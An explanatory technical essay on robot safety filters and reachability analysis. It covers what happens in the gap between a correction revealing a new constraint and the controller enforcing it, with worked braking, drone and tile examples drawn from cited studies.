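# Safety guarantees in the gap between learning a new constraint and enforcing it

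## What happens between a correction and its enforcement

Automated systems that could hurt someone often have a separate safety component, software that checks each action the system is about to take against a model of what is dangerous and steps in when the two conflict. Engineers normally compute that model before deployment, from a list of conditions the system must avoid. But a person, a sensor or an accident may reveal a missing constraint while the system is already running. Working out what the new constraint implies takes time, and until that is done, the system keeps acting under a safety model that its operators know is wrong. Most of the theory about this interval comes from control engineering and formal methods, but developers of language models face a version of it whenever they learn that a safeguard has a hole.

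Santos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, simulated a robot driving through a living room with a floor mat and a set of barbells in one corner. The robot's mapping software could not tell the mat from open floor by its shape, so a person had to state the constraint in words ("Avoid the floor mat and weights"). In one test, the person did so only 12 seconds into the drive.

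A correction is information showing that a constraint is missing or wrong. The gap is the time between a correction and the moment the system enforces the new constraint, and the interim policy is what the system does during the gap. In that test, the robot kept driving under the old safety model while other programs worked on the new one. Recomputing the safety model took 3 seconds, during which the robot could travel 3 metres across the living room at its top speed of 1 metre per second. It could not stop and wait, because its slowest speed in the simulation was 0.1 metres per second.

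Even if a robot can stop, stopping may do harm. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds and spilled it, because the water tilted by 22.3 degrees. A stop that took the liquid's motion into account lasted 0.87 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.3 degrees. The gentler stop has to begin earlier, and a late correction may not leave time for it.

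### The stages of the gap

The gap begins when the correction arrives. The system then infers a constraint from it. In the home robot, a vision-language model (a neural network that relates pictures to text) drew a box around the mat in the camera image, and a projection step placed the box on the floor plan. Next, a solver recomputes which situations are safe under the longer list of forbidden ones. A person or a program checks the result and installs it in the running controller. Finally, the robot has to be in a place that the new constraint allows and from which it can keep obeying that constraint.

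Installing a correction can fail. In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) simulated a wheeled robot whose controller acted 50 times a second, while a solver typically updated the safety model one to three times a second. The controller therefore used each version of the model for roughly 17 to 50 steps. One of ten runs with their faster algorithm failed, and the logs showed a delay in passing two updates from the solver to the controller, which the team offers as a possible explanation.

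Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that when a new safe region replaces an old one, the robot must already be inside the new region at that instant. This condition is easy to overlook because computation alone cannot satisfy it. A controller that has enforced only the old region cannot guarantee it, so the designer has to check it at each update or keep an extra margin.

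Tsai and colleagues make a related distinction between the validity of a protection (whether the active constraint is the right one) and its viability (whether the robot can still meet it). The robot can lose viability while validity is being restored. They also argue that the relevant delay runs from observing a change to altering the robot's physical motion, so it includes perception, the controller update and any movements the robot has already committed to. By that measure, a fast solver shortens only part of the gap.

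### States, safe sets and the safety filter

The state of a system, written x, is the list of numbers that describes its situation well enough to predict what each action will do. For the home robot, the state has three entries, two for position on the floor and one for heading. The constraint set contains the states the system may occupy, and the failure set contains all the others. The correction "Avoid the floor mat" adds states to the failure set.

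A system can be outside the failure set and still be unable to avoid entering it. Derajić illustrates this with a robot driving straight at a wall. Let p be the distance to the wall, s the speed of approach and b the strongest braking available. The robot satisfies the constraint as long as p ≥ 0, but it can avoid a collision only if p ≥ s²/(2b). At 1 metre per second, with braking of 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1 metre to stop. If it is half a metre from the wall at that speed, it still satisfies the constraint, but no controller can prevent the collision.

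Safety over time therefore requires a stronger condition, control invariance. A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, some choice of actions can keep the system in the set forever. The largest such set inside the constraint set is called the safe set, or viability kernel. For the robot approaching the wall, the safe set consists of the states in which its distance to the wall is at least its braking distance.

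Controllers usually store the safe set as a value function h, which assigns a number to every state, with h(x) ≥ 0 meaning that the safety model classes x as safe. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, the standard method for computing it, defines h(x) as the smallest margin to failure that the system will ever have from x onward, if the controller acts as well as possible and disturbances such as wind act as badly as possible. In the wall example this gives

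h = p − s²/2b,

the distance that would remain after an emergency stop.

A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead out of the safe set. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in the tutorial review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, stress that such filters do not depend on how the proposed action came about, so the same filter can sit behind a hand-written planner or a neural network. The filter that Tonkens and colleagues use solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

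choose the action u closest to the proposed action, subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh(x).

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the action u and the worst disturbance, and γ is a positive constant the designer picks. The inequality lets the safety margin h shrink no faster than γ times its present size. Far from danger, h is large and the planner can choose almost any action. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and the filter allows only actions that keep it from falling. A margin that starts at h₀ never falls below h₀e^(−γt), which approaches zero without crossing it.

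With γ equal to 1 per second and the numbers above, a robot moving at 1 metre per second may coast when it is 2 metres from the wall. It must apply at least half its braking power at 1.5 metres and all of it at 1 metre. Santos and colleagues use a more abrupt version, which leaves the planner's action unchanged inside the safe set and replaces it with the best avoiding action at the edge. They set this edge slightly inside the computed boundary to allow for delays.

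A correction can break the conditions that the guarantee depends on. The state must start with h ≥ 0, some available action must always satisfy the inequality, and the region where h ≥ 0 must contain no failure states. A new obstacle inside that region immediately breaks the last condition. Installing a corrected h restores that condition, but the new h may be negative at the robot's current state, and the robot may have no action strong enough to satisfy the inequality.

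### Why recomputation takes time

The usual solver lays a grid over all possible states and stores a value of h at each grid point. It starts with each point's margin to failure and works backward in time. At each point, it finds the best action against the worst disturbance, adjusts the stored value for their combined effect over a short interval, and caps the result at the margin to failure. With each pass, the values account for a longer period of the system's motion. The solver repeats this until the values stop changing, which is the basic check that the answer is ready.

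The computation is demanding because the grid is large. With 31 points for each state variable, four variables need about 920,000 grid points and six need almost 900 million. Tonkens and colleagues put the usual limit at fewer than six variables, and Derajić puts it at roughly five or six, with computation times of seconds to minutes. A solution is also valid only for the constraint used to compute it, so each correction requires a new computation. Santos and colleagues shortened theirs with a warm start, beginning from the previous solution.

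The delay has recently shrunk a great deal for small systems. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) reports a solver for graphics processors that handles a standard pursuit problem with three state variables in 9 milliseconds and one with four in 16 milliseconds. Earlier work typically spent minutes to hours on such a computation before deployment, then used the result as a fixed table. The home robot's problem also has three variables, so a 3-second recomputation no longer looks like a necessary part of its gap. However, the computation still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A robot arm with seven joints has fourteen if the model tracks the speed of each joint, which is too many for a grid of useful resolution.

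Another approach is to do the computation in advance for a whole family of constraints. Derajić trains neural networks that produce a safety function from the robot's latest observation. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that, during operation, accepts an image of an outcome to avoid and adapts its interventions to it. Such methods replace recomputation with a quick query, but they give up the proof of safety. As Derajić notes, training a network on exact solutions does not transfer their guarantees to the network, and good performance in trials does not replace a formal certificate.

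### Tightening and loosening updates

How much a slow recomputation matters depends on whether the update loosens or tightens the constraint. Loosening enlarges the set of states from which the system can stay safe, while tightening shrinks it.

Suppose the wall is 1 metre further away than the robot's map showed. The old safe set is still control invariant and lies entirely inside the new constraint set. If the filter keeps using the old h, the only harm is that the robot stops earlier than necessary, however long the new computation takes.

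Now suppose the wall is 1 metre nearer. The old h overstates the margin by 1 metre in every state. A robot moving at 1 metre per second, 2 metres from the wall according to the old model, is really 1 metre away and must brake fully at once. The old filter lets it coast, and a moment later a collision is unavoidable even though the filter has worked as designed. Tonkens and colleagues call a state a false positive if the current safety model classes it as safe but it lies outside the true safe set. Tightening updates create such states, and the danger in the gap is that the system is already in one or drifts into one.

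Like new obstacles, weaker brakes or stronger wind shrink the safe set, even when the map is perfect. Halving the braking power in the wall example doubles the stopping distance from 1 metre to 2. Tonkens and colleagues flew a small quadcopter through a narrow passage in which a fan produced a crosswind. The map was correct, but the quadcopter drifted into the wall in all ten trials when its filter assumed still air. It got through in nine when the filter accounted for the measured wind. In another experiment, an obstacle came into view only after the quadcopter had cleared a larger one. The quadcopter collided in all ten trials when the filter kept to its initial map. The updating filter converged again in under 2 seconds, and the quadcopter avoided the obstacle every time. These flights used simulated sensing and motion-capture cameras, so they isolate the effect of a stale safety model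 from the errors of real perception.

Designers can sometimes choose whether new observations will tighten or loosen a robot's constraints. That quadcopter treated unseen space as free, so each obstacle it discovered tightened its constraints. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) instead treats everything the robot has not yet seen as an obstacle. New observations can then only add free space, so the most recent safe set remains safe to use until the next one is ready. This makes the robot more cautious, especially early on, when most of its surroundings are still unknown. The safety argument also depends on nothing in the environment moving and on the sensors making no errors within their range.

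This approach would not have helped with the floor mat. The robot's sensors had already mapped the mat as open floor, and the spoken command prohibited space that the safety model had marked as safe. Corrections from people often tighten constraints in this way, since people tend to speak up when a system is about to do something they object to. Many updates also loosen some constraints while tightening others. A sofa that moves across the room frees one patch of floor and blocks another. The old safe set now contains some unsafe states, so the designer has to treat the change as tightening.

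### Four grades of guarantee

A designer can promise more or less about the gap. In order of what they offer on the new constraint, the possible guarantees are:

1. No violation: the system never breaks the new constraint.
2. Bounded violation: the system may break it, but only by a limited amount or for a limited time.
3. Eventual satisfaction: the system comes to obey it at some point, with no stated deadline.
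4. Old constraint only: the system goes on obeying the constraint it had before the correction.

The system can guarantee no violation only if its state is in the new safe set when the correction arrives and the interim policy keeps it there, even though the system has not yet computed the set's boundary. If the state is already outside the set, no interim policy can guarantee this.

Bounded violation is often the realistic aim, and whether it is good enough depends on the harm. Two seconds of dirty wheels on a mat is a nuisance, but two seconds in the space where someone is lifting weights could cause an injury. Soft constraints, a common engineering technique, discourage violations without capping them. As Schoellig and colleagues describe, they add a slack variable to the inequality and penalise its size, so that the optimisation still has a solution when the hard constraint is impossible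 to meet. A bound has to come from elsewhere, for instance from limiting both the system's speed and the length of the gap. When the command came too late, the home robot took the action that would get it out of the unsafe set as fast as possible. That policy is sensible, but it does not limit how long the robot might stay there.

Proofs about recomputation tend to support eventual satisfaction at most, and sometimes less. Tonkens and colleagues prove that if their computation converges, the result is a valid safety function, but they give no rate of convergence. One of their algorithms also reduces the false positive states as it runs. They add that even this does not guarantee the system's safety after an unexpected tightening, because the robot may already be in a state that has just become unsafe. The robot could then collide with something before the filter is corrected.

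An unmodified filter guarantees only the old constraint. After a loosening update, this is equivalent to the strongest guarantee, because every state in the old safe set also satisfies the new constraint. After a tightening update, it does not ensure that the new constraint is met at all. The home robot would avoid every wall but drive straight across the mat. Guaranteeing the old constraint is still useful, because neither bounded violation nor eventual satisfaction includes it. For example, a robot that leaves the mat by the quickest route can run into the furniture on the way.

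## When a new constraint can still be met

Whether a system can always satisfy a new constraint depends first on its state when it learns of it. From some states, no controller can guarantee compliance, however fast it recomputes. This follows almost directly from the definition of the safe set.

### The limit on every method

Suppose a correction shrinks the constraint set from C to C′. Let S be the old safe set, the largest control invariant set inside C, and let S′ be the new safe set, the largest control invariant set inside C′. Since C′ lies inside C, S′ is also a control invariant set inside C, so S contains it. A tighter constraint therefore shrinks the safe set or leaves it unchanged.

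A new constraint leaves the safe set unchanged if it forbids only states from which failure was already unavoidable. For example, a robot that needs 1 metre to stop from 1 metre per second can't avoid hitting a wall 10 centimetres ahead at that speed, so forbidding that state removes nothing from the safe set.

If a state x lies in S but outside S′, no controller can keep the system inside C′ forever from x, whatever disturbances occur. If one could, consider the set of all states the system might pass through under that controller, including x. From each of these states, the controller would keep the system within the set, so the set would be a control invariant set inside C′. But S′ contains every control invariant set inside C′, so x would have to lie in S′, which contradicts the assumption that it lies outside.

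This argument does not depend on recomputation time. A solver that produced S′ at the instant of the correction would only show sooner that the system was outside S′. The argument shows that safety cannot be guaranteed against the worst disturbance, but a favorable gust of wind may still save a drone that had no safe action. If the model contains no disturbances, the violation is certain.

Taking the old safe set and removing the states from which the system cannot avoid the new obstacle can give a set larger than S′. Derajić points out that a robot may be able to avoid either the new obstacle or the old ones, but not both. Swerving around one may take it into another. Tonkens and colleagues tested this method on a simulated wheeled robot that had to keep moving at 0.1 metres per second or more. They computed a value function for each of two obstacles and took the smaller value at each state.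 The combined function wrongly classed a region between the obstacles as safe, and robots that enforced the separate constraints collided.

### A sufficient condition

The system never violates the new constraint if every state it could occupy between the correction and the end of the gap, under its interim policy and any disturbance the model allows, lies in S′. This is because S′ contains no forbidden states, and the new filter takes over in a state from which the system can stay safe.

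The system has not yet computed S′, but the designer can use a principle from motion planning. A collision-free path that ends in a safe state is safe throughout, because the system can stay safe from any point on the path by following the rest of it. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (Lim, Achermann and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle to aircraft. The designer therefore has to check only that the path avoids the newly forbidden states and ends in a state known to be safe. For a wheeled robot in a room where nothing else moves, standing still on permitted floor is such a state. If the robot knows where the forbidden zone is and can stop short of it, it can meet the new constraint without knowing the rest of S′.

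For obstacles that sensors discover, designers can try to satisfy the condition in advance. Derajić assumes that any unseen failure states are far enough away for the robot to avoid them once they come into view. He treats this as a requirement on the sensors and the operating speed, because a controller cannot act on information it does not have. A person's correction has no equivalent of sensor range, so someone may object to the floor mat when the robot is 5 metres away or when it is about to drive onto it.

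### A time-and-distance budget

Suppose a robot is driving straight ahead at v = 2 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by a = 2 metres per second squared. It learns of a forbidden zone d = 5 metres ahead, and recomputing its safety model takes T = 3 seconds. If it carries on at the same speed until the new model is ready and then brakes, it needs

vT + v²/2a = 6 + 1 = 7 metres,

so it ends up 2 metres inside the zone. It crosses the boundary after 2.5 seconds, before the solver has even finished. If it brakes as soon as the correction arrives, it stops after 1 metre, with 4 metres to spare.

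At this speed, a robot 7 metres or more from the zone can carry on as before. From 1 metre up to 7, it can meet the constraint only by changing its behaviour before the new model is ready. At less than 1 metre, it is already outside the new safe set, and braking cannot keep it out of the zone.

Setting the distance needed equal to d gives the highest speed at which the robot could carry on through the whole gap:

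v = √(a²T² + 2ad) − aT = √56 − 6 ≈ 1.48 metres per second.

Doubling the braking power raises this limit only to 1.56 metres per second, while halving the recomputation time raises it to 2.39. Even if the brakes stopped the robot instantly, the limit would be 1.67, the speed at which it covers 5 metres in 3 seconds. With the original brakes and no recomputation delay, the limit would be 4.47 metres per second. Above that speed, a correction that arrives when the robot is 5 metres from the zone is too late for any method.

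The robot can stay within the budget without stopping if it brakes at once to about 1.46 metres per second and holds that speed. It can then wait for the new model and still stop at the boundary. This leaves no margin for error. The calculation also assumes that the brakes act instantly, that the robot has the exact value of d and that it cannot steer around the zone.

Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, measured the parts of such a budget on a small drone that dodges approaching balls. Each ball acts as a new constraint, and the drone has to begin its dodge before the ball comes within a critical distance

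d_crit = R + v_c(t_lat + t_evade).

Here R is the distance between centres that counts as a collision, v_c is the speed at which the ball and drone approach each other, t_lat is the time from first detecting the ball to commanding the dodge, and t_evade is the time the drone needs to move far enough sideways. Processing a radar frame took about 14 milliseconds, deciding to dodge typically took another 61, and the movement took 330. At the highest measured closing speed, 14.6 metres per second, the ball and drone would get 5.9 metres closer in that total time. The drone avoided the ball in all 20 tethered indoor flights and all 39 outdoor manoeuvres.

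Faster computation would help this drone little, because the physical movement takes more than four times as long as all the steps before it. Mandaokar and Rinner conclude that the drone's safe speed depends mainly on how far away it can detect obstacles, how accurately it estimates their velocity and how agile it is. For the home robot, with its 3-second update, computation was the larger part of the problem.

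Their calculations also show that an earlier formula for a drone's top speed can permit a speed that is too high. The formula requires only that the drone finish its sidestep by the time it reaches the obstacle, but the drone needs clearance throughout the encounter. With a detection range of 2 metres and a sideways acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, the formula permits 3.44 metres per second. At that speed the critical distance is 2.23 metres, so the obstacle is already too close when the drone first detects it.

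### How late a spoken correction can be

Santos and colleagues varied when a person told the simulated home robot to avoid the floor mat and weights. The command came 6, 9 or 12 seconds into the drive, and updating the filter took 3 seconds. When the command came at 6 or 9 seconds, the new filter was ready in time and the robot stayed out of the area. When it came at 12 seconds, the filter was ready too late for the robot to avoid the area completely.

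In another test, the robot used a planner that received the same spoken constraints but had no safety filter. When the command came at 9 seconds, the robot slowed down but could not turn fast enough to avoid the mat. The filtered robot succeeded with the same warning, so the constraint could still be met and the failure came from the planner.

The failure at 12 seconds is harder to interpret. The robot may already have been outside the new safe set when the person spoke, in which case no controller could have guaranteed success. Or it may have been inside and left during the 3 seconds it drove under the old model. Since the controller set the simulated robot's speed directly, slowing to the minimum at once would have cut the distance covered in the gap from as much as 3 metres to about 0.3. A run with that interim policy would help distinguish the two explanations. The three command times,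 all from one room and one route, place the deadline there between 9 and 12 seconds. The physical robot in the same study could stop completely, but it was told to avoid a taped-off area at the start of the drive, so that trial did not test a late correction.

### When the system cannot stop

Braking is the simplest baseline controller for a wheeled robot because it ends in a state the robot can hold for as long as necessary. A fixed-wing aircraft has no such state, since it must keep moving to stay in the air. Lim and colleagues planned flights for a small aircraft that had to stay between 50 and 120 metres from the ground in the Alps. It could climb at no more than 8.6 degrees, or about 15 metres for every 100 metres forward, and its tightest turn had a radius of 67 metres. In a steep valley, such an aircraft can reach a point where it can neither climb over the terrain ahead nor turn round,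 long before it hits anything.

Instead of stopping, the aircraft flies in a level circle. If it can complete one lap without leaving the permitted band of heights, it can keep circling, so the planner only needs to check one lap. The planner looks for collision-free paths that begin and end in such circles. While the aircraft is circling, the operator can plan the next flight without a deadline, at least until the battery runs low. The team demonstrated the method on a real flight in a steep alpine valley.

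This is a good interim policy for an aircraft that can reach a suitable circle. However, the circles exist only above flatter terrain, so an aircraft in a narrow valley may be some distance from the nearest one when a correction arrives. It then has to reach a circle without entering the newly forbidden airspace. If the correction closes the airspace around that circle, the aircraft has to find another.

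The simulated home robot could have used the same manoeuvre. At its slowest speed and fastest turn, it would have driven in a circle with a radius of 10 centimetres. The model also included disturbances of up to 0.1 metres per second along each axis. These could have moved the circle up to 30 centimetres along each axis during a 3-second gap, so the robot would have needed a margin for drift.

### When the system is already outside

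Suppose the robot in the braking example learns of the zone only when it is d = 0.8 metres away. It needs 1 metre to stop, so it intrudes by 0.2 metres even if it brakes at once. It crosses the boundary at 0.89 metres per second and stops 0.45 seconds later. If it can accelerate backwards as strongly as it brakes, it leaves the zone after another 0.45 seconds. Immediate braking limits the violation to 20 centimetres and about 0.9 seconds. If the robot waited 3 seconds for its new safety model before braking, it would stop 6.2 metres past the boundary.

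A better safety model does not change the 20 centimetres. Tonkens and colleagues' theorem, "Safer with every iteration", is about the model, and they warn that it does not protect a system already in a false positive state. When the solver corrects that state's label, the robot is still moving at 2 metres per second, 0.8 metres from the zone. To encourage a return, they suggest either sending the planner towards the nearest state in the current safe set or making the filter's inequality stricter while that set is shrinking. The robot may have no action strong enough to satisfy the stricter inequality.

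In theory, the ordinary filter inequality, dh/dt ≥ −γh, already requires a return to the safe set. When h is negative, the right-hand side is positive, so h has to rise. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) describes a filter that uses this property to move a robot out of the unsafe set, and distinguishes this recovery from the guarantee of staying in the safe set. The distinction matters when braking is limited. In the example, h is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. Under full braking, the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays at −0.2 and no available action satisfies the inequality until the robot has stopped and begun to reverse.

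To guarantee a return, the designer must hold some control power in reserve. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues do this with two nested sets. They compute an outer set in which the system could remain even if an imaginary disturbance pushed it at every step. They then shrink this set by a fixed factor, say to 90 per cent of its size, and the filter treats the inner set as safe. Because the disturbance never occurs, the control power that would have countered it is available for recovery. They choose the two sets so that some permitted action can bring the system from anywhere in the outer set into the inner set in a single step.

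The filter can ask for a gentler return. Let r(x) be the factor by which the inner set would have to grow to just reach the state x, and let h(x) = 1 − r(x). A state 10 per cent outside the inner set then has h = −0.1. The filter requires the shortfall to shrink by at least a fraction c at each step:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − c)h(x).

With c = 0.3, less than a tenth of the original shortfall remains after seven steps. Because the shortfall never grows, the system cannot leave the outer set. It also converges to the inner set, but for c below 1, the inequality alone does not set a time by which the system must be fully inside. Setting c = 1 requires the system to return in one step, which makes the intervention more abrupt.

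Wabersich and colleagues simulated a chain of five inverted pendulums with ten state variables, started it outside the inner set and proposed random actions at every step. The filter consistently brought the system back. Their experiment on a real electric motor did not test recovery, because another control loop kept the motor inside the inner set throughout.

The theorem covers linear systems with convex constraints, and it requires the outer set to satisfy those constraints. A system between the two sets has therefore entered a safety buffer but has not violated a constraint. To cover a real violation after a correction, the outer set would have to satisfy the old constraint and the inner set the new one. That could work when an operator lowers all of a machine's limits by 10 per cent while it is running. If the designer has already computed an outer set that works with a 90 per cent inner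 set, the filter can bring the machine within the new limits without breaking the old ones or needing a new safe set first. The floor mat does not fit this pattern, because a convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a line between two permitted places on the living room floor may cross the mat.

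## Acting on a constraint that is only partly known

In the examples so far, the robot knew exactly where the forbidden zone was, but a correction rarely specifies the zone so precisely. If a person says "not there" as a robot approaches a floor mat, the forbidden zone may be the mat, the mat and the weights beside it, or that whole end of the room. The robot has to act before it has enough evidence to determine which.

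### Forbidding whatever might be forbidden

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* that infinitely many constraints can often explain the same evidence. They describe each candidate constraint by a list of numbers, such as the positions of a box's sides. The evidence rules out some of these lists, and the rest form the set of consistent constraints. Some states are permitted under every constraint in this set, some are forbidden under every one, and the rest are permitted under some and forbidden under others.

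A cautious interim rule is to rule out every state forbidden by any constraint consistent with the evidence. A path that avoids all these states obeys the true constraint, whichever candidate that is. If the path also ends in a state where the robot can safely remain, the robot can follow it before recomputing its safe set.

For example, a robot might be crossing a five-by-five floor of tiles where the forbidden zone is a rectangle of whole tiles. It enters from the left along the middle row, and a person objects as it is about to enter the centre tile. The zone must therefore contain that tile, which leaves three possible positions for each side of the rectangle and 81 possible rectangles. Together they cover the whole floor. But the robot has already crossed the two tiles to the left of the centre without an objection. If that means those tiles are allowed, the zone can't extend left of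 the centre column. That leaves 27 rectangles, which together cover the 15 tiles in the three right-hand columns.

Suppose the true zone has only four tiles: the centre tile, the one to its right, and the two directly below them. Further evidence narrows the possibilities as follows.

| Evidence, in order of arrival | Consistent rectangles | Tiles the cautious rule forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Objection at the centre tile | 81 | 25 |
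| No objection on the two tiles to its left | 27 | 15 |
| Objection at the tile to the right of the centre | 18 | 15 |
| Permission for the top tile of the centre column | 12 | 12 |
| Permission for the last tile of the middle row | 6 | 8 |

The second objection removes a third of the candidates but frees no tiles, because the largest remaining rectangle still covers all 15. The two permissions free seven tiles. A person who speaks up only when something is wrong may therefore leave a cautious robot as restricted as before.

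The caution can also make a task impossible. If the robot is heading for the top right corner, it has no permitted route until it learns that the top tile of the centre column is allowed, which opens the whole top row. It cannot learn this by driving onto the tile, because the cautious rule forbids that. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes a similar limit for controllers that use only policies (rules for choosing actions) that are safe under every model still consistent with the data. Exploration can enlarge this set of policies, but it cannot reach a separate group of safe policies if getting there requires using policies that might be unsafe.

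The missing evidence has to come from a sensor that works at a distance or from a person. To get more useful demonstrations, *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses start and goal points near the suspected edge of the forbidden region, so that a demonstrator taking a short, safe path is likely to pass along that edge.

### Acting on probabilities

The cautious rule may leave no way to finish a task, so Chou and colleagues assign a probability to each consistent constraint. They begin with a prior, which is uniform in their experiments. When evidence arrives, they remove the constraints it contradicts and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

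After the first objection in the tile example, each of the 27 rectangles has a probability of 1/27. The forbidden zone reaches the top row in nine of them, so a route to the corner along that row has a two in three chance of being allowed. A planner can choose the route most likely to be allowed, or weigh that chance against the route's length. The robot then sets off, updates the probabilities from its sensor readings and changes its plan if necessary.

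Chou and colleagues look for the constraints that are consistent with demonstrations by someone who acts safely and nearly as efficiently as possible. A detour suggests that something blocked the direct route. For constraints made of boxes, their algorithm finds the largest block of parameter values that would explain the demonstrations, removes it from the search and repeats until no such blocks are left. They prove that the algorithm ends and that its result includes every consistent value.

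In one experiment, a quadcopter crossed a maze using a sensor that detected obstacles within 2 metres. Five demonstrations had revealed five obstacles but little about their size. A planner that obeyed every constraint consistent with the demonstrations needed 6.29 units of control effort, nearly five times the average of 1.28 for the planner that used probabilities. An optimistic planner averaged 5.51 because it explored a likely dead end. The quadcopter could try uncertain routes without risking a collision because the planner also kept it out of states from which a collision would be inevitable.

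In another experiment, the quadcopter carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size, with too little time to reach the goal while obeying every possible constraint. The planner that used probabilities broke an average of 0.54 constraints per run, compared with 9.10 for a planner that avoided only what every candidate constraint forbade. An average of 0.54 may be acceptable for a motor's torque limit, but not for the space around a person. Both experiments drew the true constraint from the same distribution the planner assumed, so they do not test what happens when the assumed probabilities are wrong.

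### Building on behaviour known to be safe

A designer can also start from examples of safe behaviour and permit only what follows from them. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, describe each policy by a list f of expected totals, such as seconds spent close to people and metres driven on a rug. In their model, each constraint limits a weighted sum of these totals:

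w · f ≤ c,

where the weights w and the limit c are unknown. If two policies with totals f₁ and f₂ both satisfy the constraint, so does any mixture of them, because

w · (λf₁ + (1 − λ)f₂) = λ(w · f₁) + (1 − λ)(w · f₂) ≤ c

for any λ between 0 and 1. For example, suppose one safe policy spends 4 seconds near people and never touches the rug, while another keeps away from people but drives 6 metres on the rug. A robot that chooses between them by tossing a coin averages 2 seconds and 3 metres, which must also be within the limits.

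The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the hull is safe, even if we don't know how many constraints there are or what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. They also prove that no larger set has this guarantee, because some constraint that fits the demonstrations would forbid any given policy outside the hull. In this family of constraints, the hull therefore contains exactly the policies that the cautious rule permits.

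The hull mixes whole policies rather than places on the floor, so a robot that chooses at random between passing the mat on the left and on the right never drives across the mat. However, the guarantee applies to averages. If the limit is an average of 10 seconds near people, a policy can satisfy it and still exceed 10 seconds in some runs. When the designer estimates the totals from a finite number of runs, the guarantee also allows a small excess over the limit and a small chance of a larger one.

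Such a hull could serve as an interim policy, but only if the demonstrations satisfy the new constraint. After the correction about the mat, the designer would have to discard every earlier drive that crossed it, and the remaining hull may be too small for the task. The number of demonstrations needed for the hull to include the best safe policy grows with the number of corners of the true safe set. With ten constraints and six features, that number can be on the order of 1,000.

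Demonstrations also reflect the abilities of whoever gave them. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for an idealised method, a constraint learned from safe demonstrations covers every state from which failure is inevitable, not just the failure states. In the wall example, a system trained on a careful driver's demonstrations learns to keep that driver's braking distance from the wall.

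This can shorten the gap, since the learned constraint already accounts for how the vehicle moves. But a robot with weaker brakes needs more room, so the constraint it learned from that driver would classify some unsafe states as safe. Qadri and colleagues warn against transferring learned constraints between systems that move differently. Demonstrations can also make a constraint too strict. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) notes that its method may treat safe states as forbidden if the expert happened to avoid them.

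### How accurately a robot infers a spoken constraint

Santos and colleagues measured how well their home robot turned a spoken command into a forbidden area. They tried four phrases in each of two simulated rooms and divided the area the robot inferred by the true area. For "floor mat and weights", the ratio was 0.83. For the vaguer "exercise station", it was 4.04, because the image model marked most of the room. In a hallway with a rug, the ratio stayed close to 1 whether the person called it a carpet, a rug, an expensive rug or the rug in the hallway.

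The ratio can be near 1 even when the robot has marked the wrong area, since it can miss part of the true area and forbid the same amount of floor elsewhere. A ratio of 0.83 means the robot missed at least 17 per cent of the true area, and a ratio of 4.04 means it wrongly forbade floor at least three times the size of the true area. The measured overlap between the two areas was fairly low throughout. The robot ignored parts of the image beyond a set distance to avoid marking distant free floor as forbidden, so it often missed the far side of the area. In these tests, this did not seriously affect its driving, which depended mostly on what was nearby.

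Inferring too small an area is more dangerous than inferring too large a one. If the inferred area is too small, the robot's safety model contains false positive states, which it treats as safe although they are not. The filter lets the robot drive into the missing part of the area and detects nothing wrong, so people may discover the error only when someone objects again or the robot does harm. If the inferred area is too large, the robot takes a detour or refuses to move, which a person can see and correct, usually before any harm occurs.

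Suppose that entering a forbidden tile does 100 times as much harm as a needless detour. The robot should then avoid any tile with more than a 1 per cent chance of being forbidden. After the first objection, each of the 15 uncertain tiles has at least a one in nine chance, so the robot should avoid them all, as the cautious rule requires. If entering a forbidden tile did only five times as much harm as a detour, the threshold would be 20 per cent and the robot could use the two right-hand corner tiles.

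Forbidding too large an area can cause harm. The area may include the robot's current position, so the filter tries to drive the robot out of a place where it was safe, or it may block the only way out of a room. Santos and colleagues' update rule makes such mistakes hard to undo, because it adds each newly inferred area to the forbidden set and never removes one. If someone said "exercise station" and then explained more precisely, most of the room would still be closed to the robot.

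### Computing the new safe set before the correction

Even when the new constraint is clear, the system needs time to recompute its safe set. Designers can do much of this work in advance if they know what kind of change to expect. For example, the value function for the robot approaching a wall, h = p − s²/(2b), works for any braking power b. At a distance of p = 1.5 metres and a speed of s = 1 metre per second, h is 0.5 when b is 0.5. If the robot learns that its braking power has fallen to 0.25, it only has to substitute the new value, which gives h = −0.5. The update is immediate, but the negative value means the robot is already outside the safe set.

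*Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) extends this idea to systems with no such formula. The designer describes the possible changes with one or more parameters, such as wind strength, a vehicle's turning ability or an obstacle's size. The method treats these parameters as extra state variables that stay constant as the system moves, and solves the reachability problem for the enlarged state before deployment. During operation, the system evaluates the solution at the current state and parameter values to get h.

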